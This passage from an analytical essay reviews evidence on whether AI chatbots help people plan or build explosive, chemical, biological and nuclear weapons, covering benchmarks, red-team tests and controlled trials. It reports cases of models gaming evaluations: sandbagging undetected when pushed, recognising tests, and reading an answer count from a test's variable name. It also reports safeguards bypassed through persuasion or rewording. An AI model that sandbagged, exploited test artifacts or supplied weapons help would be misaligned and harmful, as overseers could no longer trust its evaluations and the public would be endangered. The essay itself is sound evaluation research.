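| 20% | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 9.3 |

The chatbot makes almost no difference for a patient and committed attacker, but it could matter a great deal for someone who loses interest easily. The length of the delay matters just as much. If planning without a chatbot took only two weeks, the ratio in the middle row would fall from 1.7 to 1.1.

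The table probably overstates the effect in the bottom row. Someone who would give up during ten weeks of reading is also likely to give up during the building, so people who get through the planning stage only with a chatbot's help may have much less than a 0.1 chance of finishing. They will also have learned less, because spending weeks comparing sources teaches a person something about why each step is there, which helps when something goes wrong. Someone handed a finished plan would have to ask for help at that point, though the chatbot would still be available to answer.

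Walker's side also has something to prove, because a recipe being public doesn't mean that a particular person has found it, recognised it as correct and understood it. Plenty of what circulates about explosives is wrong, and a beginner has no way to tell which versions work. If chatbots are better than beginners at picking those out, they add something even when every version is public, but they add little if they repeat bad recipes about as often as a search would turn them up. Settling this would require comparing the failure rate of chatbot instructions with that of instructions found by searching, and the BBC's one successful device doesn't establish either rate.

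The critics could also win the argument by showing that a lack of information was never what stopped people. If would-be bombers mostly fail at getting materials, doing the practical work or keeping their plans secret, better instructions would help them little. Neither GAO nor the BBC set out to test whether past attempts failed for these reasons.

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described to LBC a concern that applies even when the information isn't secret. He accepts that terrorist manuals have always existed, but said a terrorist who wanted this sort of information used to have to meet someone and win their trust by proving they weren't an informant. Now, he said, the same material is available online immediately, without risk or the need to give a name.

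Hall's argument is a good reply to the idea that availability is all or nothing. Meeting a stranger to ask about bombs is risky and slow, and the risk must have put some people off. But most of the change he describes came with the internet, well before chatbots. A search engine, which is part of the baseline, is also fast and requires no one to vouch for the user. Hall shows that easier access can matter, but not how much easier a chatbot makes it.

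A commercial chatbot is also not obviously the more anonymous of the two. Someone who follows GAO's method gives a company a record of hundreds of prompts, about a third of them refused if that company's breakdown is typical, and may have their account suspended. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer sends no such record to its developer, so this objection applies only to the kind of service GAO tested.

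### The missing comparison

GAO could have added a search-only group to its tests without much difficulty. Some investigators could have had 12 hours with a chatbot, and others 12 hours with a search engine with AI-written answers switched off. The bomb squad commander could then have judged all the plans without knowing which group wrote each one. If the search group's plans were about as good, the estimate of weeks or months would be wrong, and Walker would be right about planning. If they were much worse, the fact that the information is already public would be a weak defense for the companies.

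The investigators' skills would also need to match. GAO's investigators spent part of their 12 hours getting past safeguards, which someone using a search engine doesn't have to do. Someone patient enough to try hundreds of prompts might also have done well using a library.

For the BBC, the equivalent would have been a second device, built by the same specialist from instructions found through an ordinary search. If both devices had exploded, the result would have suggested that the chatbots gave an expert no advantage in this case. An explosion from only the device built with the chatbots' instructions would have been evidence that they did, though from a single pair. Neither result would have shown whether chatbots help beginners, and nobody can responsibly test that by giving a beginner a bomb recipe and the materials to try it.

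## Expert grading and benchmarks of weapons knowledge

GAO obtained four plans and the BBC's specialist built one device, too few cases to show how often chatbots give dangerous answers. Graded tests are much larger. Specialists write questions or requests, a model answers them, and graders score each answer for accuracy and usefulness against a written scale. Because nobody has to build anything, testers can ask about nerve agents as easily as pipe bombs and put the same questions to dozens of models.

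FORTRESS, a test from the AI data company Scale AI, contains more than 1,010 requests that experts wrote to get past safeguards. They cover CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. About half are public. The test also checks whether safeguards still allow helpful answers, since a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

The grading scale can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous requests, gives 20 answers with errors that make them useless, 15 correct answers that a quick search would also find, and 5 correct answers that a search would miss. Its failure rate is 40% if graders count every answer, 20% if they count only correct answers, and 5% if they count only correct answers that a search would miss.

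| What counts as a failure | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 40 |
| A correct answer | 20 |
| A correct answer that a search would miss | 5 |

Any of these could appear in a headline as the share of requests on which the model "helped". Only the last row includes a comparison with a baseline, and it compares texts rather than people's chances of success.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

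Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, that almost one-third of the answers gave "meaningful uplift".

The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, or about 90 per model. Twenty-three were open-weight and four were closed, and they included Claude, GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. This run covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism on the organisation's list. Requests came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, a harmless purpose or no purpose. The testers made each request once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

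Hadley does not give the full scoring scale or say who the graders were, but he describes two of the categories. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they gave what he calls "hedged compliance", warning that a request was dangerous and then answering it anyway. A test that only checked for a refusal at the start of each answer would have counted these as safe. If outright refusals gave no uplift, about three-quarters of the other answers did, so the graders seem to have dismissed fairly few of them as useless.

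Hadley defines uplift as what the model gives a person beyond what they could assemble from ordinary public sources, so confident nonsense doesn't count. But an answer can count if it gets someone to an outcome faster or more reliably, even if they would have got there anyway. This standard is looser than requiring a higher chance of end-to-end success, and it's applied to single answers, so the one-third figure doesn't mean that a third of answers would make an attack more likely to succeed.

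The benchmark compares chatbot answers with web search results, which GAO and the BBC did not do. The testers had an AI agent run equivalent searches, pooled what a competent person would find "in a comparable period", and graded the difference. This is an improvement, but the result depends on how the search was done. A chatbot answers in seconds or minutes, and a person won't find much in that time. If that is what "comparable" meant, some of the measured uplift is just saved time. The agent could also have searched poorly or refused to look for some material, and either would make the chatbots look more helpful than they were.

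The results for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive requests are less dramatic than the headline. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, while the other 12 gave none. Nine gave accurate content that someone could act on, including on explosives. With enough questions, even a model that rarely goes beyond public information is likely to do so at least once. If each model had answered ten questions, with an 8% chance each time of going beyond public information, about 15 of the 27 would have done so at least once. With a one-third chance, nearly all of them would have. Models differ a lot, so the real pattern is surely less even than this, but the one-third figure probably comes more from other kinds of request. Models complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents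 and autonomous operations.

Refusal rates also varied between weapons. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the benchmark, reports that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Many of the chemical answers probably repeated easily found information, since 12 models never beat a search on such subjects. Neither publication gives a separate figure for nuclear weapons. Hadley thinks nuclear bomb instructions get too much attention compared with harms that are already happening.

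Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The lowest-ranked were two Mistral models and two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed. The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Even if every answer in which they complied gave uplift, excluding them would lower the overall uplift figure only to about 28%.

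Small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a difference between models, because with about 90 answers per model, chance alone could move a score of one-third by ten percentage points in either direction. A model can also do well because it refuses or because it's too weak to help, and switching to a stronger model removes only the second protection. Hadley recommends that future tests measure willingness and uplift separately.

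With the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17% when the request gave a harmful purpose to 42% when it gave a research one. Hadley sees a structural weakness in safeguards that depend on what users say about themselves, and he is right that a liar can exploit it. But refusing everyone who asks would also shut out real researchers, and a test made up only of harmful requests can't measure how many.

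Hadley calls all of his figures lower bounds because ordinary users rephrase their requests when a model refuses. That is fair for what a persistent user could extract from these models, but less convincing for uplift, since lenient graders or a weak search would push the figure up.

He also responds to the objection that the information is already on the internet. He thinks people who raise it imagine one decisive paragraph that enables someone to build a device, when what matters is many small nudges over a long exchange, including encouragement. This is plausible, but his benchmark can't support it because each exchange consisted of only one question.

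### Expert review of long conversations

A smaller set of tests used long conversations. In February 2026, researchers at Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, posed as lone individuals exploring biological weapons and explosives. They used several leading models in their default settings and relied on persuasion rather than technical jailbreaks. Uri Klempner of Alice published an account of the tests through GNET, a research network on extremism and technology (Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*).

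Alice's reviewers had PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology. They ranked answers for safety, truthfulness and actionability, and counted an answer as a failure if it was both highly unsafe and actionable. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with every stage from acquiring a dangerous biological material to using it. No request stood out much from the one before it, and the safeguards never intervened. Another model refused a request about an explosive device but answered it after a trivial change of wording.

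Expert review is a better check than a reporter's impression because the reviewers could tell whether the science was right. It also exposes a gap in single-question tests, which can miss a model that refuses one part of a project but helps with the next. Such a model has, as Klempner puts it, "simply divided its compliance". Someone could collect the missing part elsewhere, or ask for it again later in the conversation.

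But Klempner reports no failure rate and doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the 54-page session was typical or the worst of hundreds. Truthfulness was one of the three things the reviewers ranked, but it isn't part of the definition of a failure. Perhaps they would not call a false instruction actionable, but Klempner doesn't say. The tests also had no search-only comparison. Alice earns money from the problem it describes, which doesn't make the examples false, but it has little reason to publish its unremarkable results.

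Klempner claims that each time the effort of a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If that is true, a chatbot that halved the total effort would double the number who persist, and these test results would amount to uplift. But the tests did not measure effort, and much of the effort in a weapons plot goes into things a chatbot can't do, like getting the materials.

### What developers test and publish

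In OpenAI's early expert tests, testers gave opinions rather than scores. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, mostly using a version without safety training. Other testers knew about chemical weapons and nuclear warhead verification. They concluded that the main risk was GPT-4's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and make it understandable to non-experts. Kahn told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she "didn't think it was that scary". Nobody rigorously compared the model's speed with other ways of searching. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these findings have little bearing on what current models can do.

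Hardly any of the many scores that developers now publish concern the weapons journalists ask about most. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories, but not nuclear weapons. Chemistry shares a category with biology, but the headings for the tests that decide the rating refer only to biological capabilities. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical threats, one level below its top rating (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A reader could easily mistake this for a chemistry result, though the scores behind it seem to be mostly or entirely about biology.

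OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test that shows how a developer turns answers into a rating. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, changing any taken from publications. They then wrote three questions about each, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model had to work out what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the same test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%.

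That strong result on a test of tacit knowledge makes it hard to argue that chatbots know only what is in textbooks. But the question writers knew which details of a failed experiment mattered and included them in the question. A beginner may not notice the important detail, or may report it along with several irrelevant ones. Models can ask for more information, which helps, but this test doesn't measure how well they would do with a confused user.

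OpenAI also runs harder tests, which are meant to show whether a model could help with more advanced biological threats. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all of them. In one, which involved predicting how mutations would affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting one was difficult. Such tests are still worth considering, but whether a model passes depends on a threshold that is much less certain than its score.

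Anthropic also judges chemical and biological weapons together. According to MCNAIR, it treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1 from September 2026, as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons of both kinds. The remaining question is whether the models can replace or greatly speed up the expert researchers needed for new weapons. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

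MCNAIR's reviewers knew of no automated test for that higher level newer than one from May, which involved designing RNA sequences. That is a biology task, so its results are weak evidence about chemical weapons. Anthropic also had people evaluate the model, and the chemical part of the judgment probably depends more on their assessments. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1's successor, version 5.2, on November 9.

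Few tests of chatbots' nuclear weapons knowledge have been published, in large part because governments classify the details of weapons design. Only people with security clearances may write the questions for a thorough test or grade the answers. Publishing the questions would reveal which details matter, and publishing a grade can confirm that an answer is correct. A developer could instead publish scores on unclassified reactor physics, but a good score would mainly show that the model had learned university physics.

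### Why a high score may not mean uplift

Some models have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a cybersecurity test built from publicly known software flaws. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by exploiting a different published flaw that it remembered. Scores on chemistry questions can be inflated in the same way when the questions come from textbooks or from an older benchmark discussed online.

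Unpublished material helps to avoid this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in the card based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so a model can't have memorised them. But unpublished results are scarce, and with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score. Developers also have to keep finding new results, because the old ones stop being secret once the scientists publish them.

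A high score also means little without a baseline. If a model scores 95% on a chemistry exam, a student might do as well after an afternoon with a textbook, and many tests don't make that comparison. OpenAI's laboratory test compares models with experts, but a model that beats experts at diagnosing errors may still not enable a beginner to succeed.

Tests also become less useful once all the leading models do well on them, because they can no longer distinguish between the models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, found that this has happened to many biology tasks. A smaller group of difficult tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent improvement has been concentrated there. The average score over all the questions can therefore stay nearly flat while models improve on the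 questions that matter most.

### Why a low score can hide it

A refusal usually scores zero, even if the model could have answered correctly. On OpenAI's laboratory test, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 48.44% to 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, makes a similar adjustment by excluding refused questions. If a model gets 48 of 100 questions right, gets 28 wrong and refuses 24, its raw score is 48% and its score on the questions it attempted is 63%. The adjusted score is still only an estimate of how the model would do if it answered every question, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

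Developers can avoid the problem by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for its most sensitive biology tests. Readers need to know which version was tested, because the difference can be enormous. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio tested how a variant without the separate classifiers responded to requests about evading biosecurity screening, and it rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout (SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026)). Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which approved organisations can apply for (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A low score for Fable on biology questions might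 reflect only its safeguards.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to strategically underperform in tests, it could do so without being detected, but this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its scores on the lower-level biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz wondered about sandbagging, though he said this was more because he worries about it generally than because of the scores. A small drop has many more ordinary explanations, such as random variation or more frequent refusals.

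Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In one that OpenAI has now retired, a model saw five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. Someone who knew this and guessed at random would have scored 20%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%. The newer model's score probably understates its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test's software, so the test could also overstate a model's knowledge.

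Asking a chatbot each question only once underestimates what a patient user can get, because someone who asks several times is more likely to get a correct answer at least once. The user still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy with a computer program because they can run it to see whether it works. With a chemical weapon, each wrong answer could waste weeks of work or injure the user, so extra attempts help much less.

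A grader without a security clearance can check nuclear answers only against the public record. If a model worked out a real secret, that grader would find nothing to support it and might well mark it as invented. The published score would then be lowest on the answers that worry governments most.

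## Trials comparing people with and without a model

Controlled trials, the closest available measure of uplift, work best when they are randomised. Researchers give everyone the same task and randomly assign some people to work with a model and others to have only the internet. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Ideally, the graders don't know which group produced each piece of work.

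Keeping the groups apart is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants who know each other may pass on what a model told them, and that performance bonuses give people in the comparison group a reason to cheat. Either would make the model look less useful than it is. Several trials also use versions of a model with some or all safeguards removed, so they don't measure the help an ordinary customer would get.

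### Chemical and nuclear trials exist only on paper

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people with and without a model did practical work related to chemical or nuclear weapons, even with harmless substitutes. In the few trials that touch on these subjects, people wrote plans and experts marked them. None appears to have covered designing or building a nuclear weapon.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial Meta ran on its Llama 3 models. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Meta found no significant uplift for either kind of weapon, but Llama 3 is now several generations old.

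The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is more recent and much larger, with about 135 participants each in its chemical and nuclear parts. In each part, roughly a third of the participants had six hours to write a plan with the model, and another third had six hours to write one with an ordinary search engine. The rest wrote a plan with the search engine, then returned for four more hours to revise it with the model. Neither part met the study's threshold for uplift.

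The nuclear participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to get hold of fissile material and move it across a border. They didn't plan a bomb. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 8% chance of success, and experts on crime and terrorism gave them 14%. Gupta and colleagues set their level of concern at 17% because nobody recovered the material in 4 of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers. That benchmark may be too low, since it leaves out undiscovered thefts.

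The chemical result is less clear. Revised plans improved on operational matters, such as avoiding the police, and the gain came close to the study's threshold. But everyone who revised a plan had both the model and four extra hours, and no group had only the extra hours, so the added time could explain some or all of the gain. The comparison between people who started from scratch doesn't have this problem, and it showed no technical uplift. The same threshold applied to both comparisons, though, so a modest but real benefit could easily have fallen below it.

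Anthropic ran a chemical weapons trial for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Seven chemists with doctorates planned a new chemical weapon using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group and calls the overall help moderate, but gives no scores. The plans were plausible on paper but ran into physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

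Law and ethics explain much of the lack of practical trials. An international treaty bans making chemical weapons, and a beginner who tried could kill themselves and others. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers "cannot and must not permit" anyone to carry out attack plans outside a controlled setting. For nuclear weapons, secrecy also limits practical trials, as it does knowledge tests, since researchers might not even be allowed to keep an accurate design that a participant wrote. Governments may have run their own trials in secret.

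Researchers could still run a chemistry trial with a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a weapon. Biologists have already run equivalent trials, which are the closest available evidence.

### Written plans for biological attacks

Early planning trials found little difference between people with and without a chatbot. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams spent seven weeks planning biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot from the summer of 2023 as well. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. A gap at least as large as the one between the two groups would appear about 64% of the time even if the chatbots made no difference (p = 0.64).

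OpenAI published a larger study the same year, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The experts' larger gain fits the view that people need some knowledge to use a model well, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

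The differences were larger by 2025. In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, the ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. But each group had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic reported the ratios without a statistical test, so the true figures could be quite different.

In April 2026 Anthropic described a more demanding trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

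The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the group with Opus 4.6. The best one still had two, so every protocol in the trial would have failed. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for an expert to carry out.

If every protocol would fail, better ones don't show a higher chance of success, but the improvement could still matter. Suppose critical failures occur independently and at random. A group averaging 6.6 per protocol would then write one with none about once in 735 attempts, and a group averaging 4.3 about once in 74. The assumption is invented and probably too generous, but it shows how one failing plan can be much closer to working than another.

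In Anthropic's biological planning exercise for Mythos 5 in June, all five teams of three used the model. Every plan had at least one critical gap. There was no internet-only group for comparison, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed.

People with no biology background can gain a lot from using a model on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was only about 5% without a model and 17% with one. The relative gain is large even at the low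 end of the interval, but novices with a model still got most of the answers wrong.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Only one large trial has tested whether such gains carry over to practical work. METR (2026), an evaluation group that took part, describes it as a test of whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Two earlier hands-on trials had only eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

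*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

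Participants each had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Assessors checked the samples without knowing which group they came from.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

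| Completed all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Everyone had overestimated the novices, with or without a model. The forecasters had also expected models to more than double the success rate, but the group with a model succeeded slightly less often than the group without one. That difference means very little, because one more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal.

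The model group did better on most of the other measures. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the introductory one. For 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group.

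Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend, which seems about right. The trial is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it is consistent with a smaller, useful one.

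### How a doubling can go unseen

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and about 5% succeed in both. The 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.07

The margin of error is seven percentage points either way. If a model doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, the five-point difference would be within that margin, and a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

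Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation for their own trial. They put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36%, and a tripling at 73%. Their figure for a doubling is higher than the example's partly because they tested only for improvement, not for a difference in either direction.

Trials must be much larger when success is rarer. If one person in a thousand could complete a project without a model, a trial would need more than 23,000 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. No one will run a trial that large, which is a good reason to measure plans and intermediate steps instead, even though they are less direct evidence of whether people could complete the project.

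### Why plans improved more than laboratory work

Models appear to help people much more with writing and answering questions than with practical work, but some of that gap comes from how success was measured. A plan earns points for each correct part, while participants in the laboratory trial succeeded only if they completed all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, the models' advantage was more consistent.

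Small samples could explain some of the rest. The interval for a typical laboratory task runs up to 2.62, so it includes the 2.53 from Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. The two numbers measure different things, but they don't clearly conflict.

Both of those trials used Claude Opus 4, so older models can't explain the difference between them. The models' age does matter when applying the laboratory result to the present. Participants spent most of the eight weeks with models from before August 2025, and no trial of similar size has been published with the models of 2026.

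Tacit knowledge is the most common explanation. The trial offers some support for it, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

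But a reanalysis in November 2026 found that much of the trouble had started before the hands-on work began. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer.

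The original analysis counted 56 of the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, many had ordered the right pieces along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, which puts the success rate at 12 out of 29, or 41%.

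If all 60 people who ordered materials had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, better advice on one computer-based step might have doubled the success rate for the task. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. But 17 of the 29 who started correctly still failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious barrier.

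The users' weaknesses made the models' mistakes worse. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. In the computer-based study, novices with models did worse than the models alone, so the novices failed to get or recognise some of the best answers.

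Anthropic saw a related pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while users who didn't know how carried them forward. This suggests that wrong advice and a lack of expertise shouldn't count as separate explanations.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by the SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak and their colleagues, goes further. It argues that inexperience is a weak form of protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides one good piece of evidence for this, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which specialists had thought people needed a mentor to learn. But only 5 of those 76 people completed all three core tasks, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory. Inexperience seems to be a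 weak barrier to completing single tasks but a much stronger one to completing a whole sequence of them.

### What carries over to chemistry and nuclear weapons

The 5% success rate doesn't apply to chemistry, because it depends on the particular tasks, the time allowed and the equipment. But the reasons for failure probably do, since chemical work also requires practical skill, and a model's wrong advice can ruin it from the start.

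Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5 found errors of this kind. Specialists had to check its arithmetic by hand, and its answers presented made-up quantities as confidently as those it had found in a source. Only trained chemists could have carried out its instructions for producing larger amounts. Specialists still rated its help near the level of an expert, but it gave more help to people who already knew more, so a novice may gain much less than those ratings suggest.

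The three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply about how useful it was. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

Novices in the biology trial could also fail repeatedly, which people working with poisonous chemicals can't safely do. That danger would make a model's ability to explain failures less useful, but its ability to prevent them more useful. A trial with a harmless compound could measure both effects by counting successes and the errors that would have been dangerous with a poisonous one.

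The laboratory trial is much less relevant to nuclear weapons, because its participants chose their materials from a stocked inventory, so they never faced the main obstacle, getting fissile material. The nuclear part of the Amazon study was only a written exercise, but it is more relevant because it covered obtaining the material.

Those results are of little use for judging how much a model would help a government that already has fissile material and trained staff. Such a programme could benefit more from saving experts time on difficult technical problems than from teaching novices, but no published trial has measured how much a model helps experts with hands-on work.

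## What happened when weapons knowledge became public

No published trial has tested whether people can design a nuclear weapon, with or without a chatbot, but the historical record is a rough substitute. Since 1945, a lot of what the US government knew about nuclear weapons has become public through an official report, a magazine article and the work of a persistent hobbyist. If design were the hard part, someone outside a government should have built a bomb by now, and nobody is known to have done so. This evidence is imperfect because few people have ever wanted to try, but it covers more than eighty years.

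### The official account of 1945

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a book-length history of the project that had built the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department, wrote the history, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. It described the secret laboratories and production sites and the basic physics of fission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Some officials had argued that it would help the Soviet Union, and President Truman personally decided to release it.

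In *The Smyth Report*, an essay on how the book came about, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) describes two motives for publishing it. The scientists who proposed the book thought the public needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that secrecy would collapse through many small leaks if the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the bomb didn't know what they could discuss. He wanted a clear boundary, so they were allowed to talk about anything in the book, and everything else stayed secret.

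Groves and his advisers therefore had to decide what was safe to print. They allowed a fact only if it was already known, fairly obvious or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". These rules easily admitted basic physics but excluded most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, disliked the draft chapters about the laboratory because so much of the real work had been cut for security reasons. The physics divisions made up only about 20% of its staff in August 1944, slightly more than administration.

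The people who had just built the bomb thought they could publish its principles if they withheld the practical work. Smyth's book is an imperfect guide to their thinking, because he was a physicist and naturally found physics the most interesting part, an explanation Wellerstein suspects readers underrate. But the rules also protected the practical work, and they didn't depend on Smyth's tastes.

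A chatbot that explains fission and names the wartime sites is repeating information the US government chose to publish in 1945. The government has since allowed much more into print. OSTI's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, a page on a US Energy Department history website, says that the website's information has long been available in any major university library.

### Three physicists and a library

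By the 1960s scientists had also published a large literature on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that more and more countries would get the bomb. France had become the fourth in 1960, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 by the 1970s.

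The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US documents, reports that the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no colleague could reveal, even by raising an eyebrow, that they were on the right track. According to a declassified briefing on its site, other Livermore staff could run experiments for them, but only with techniques from the open literature.

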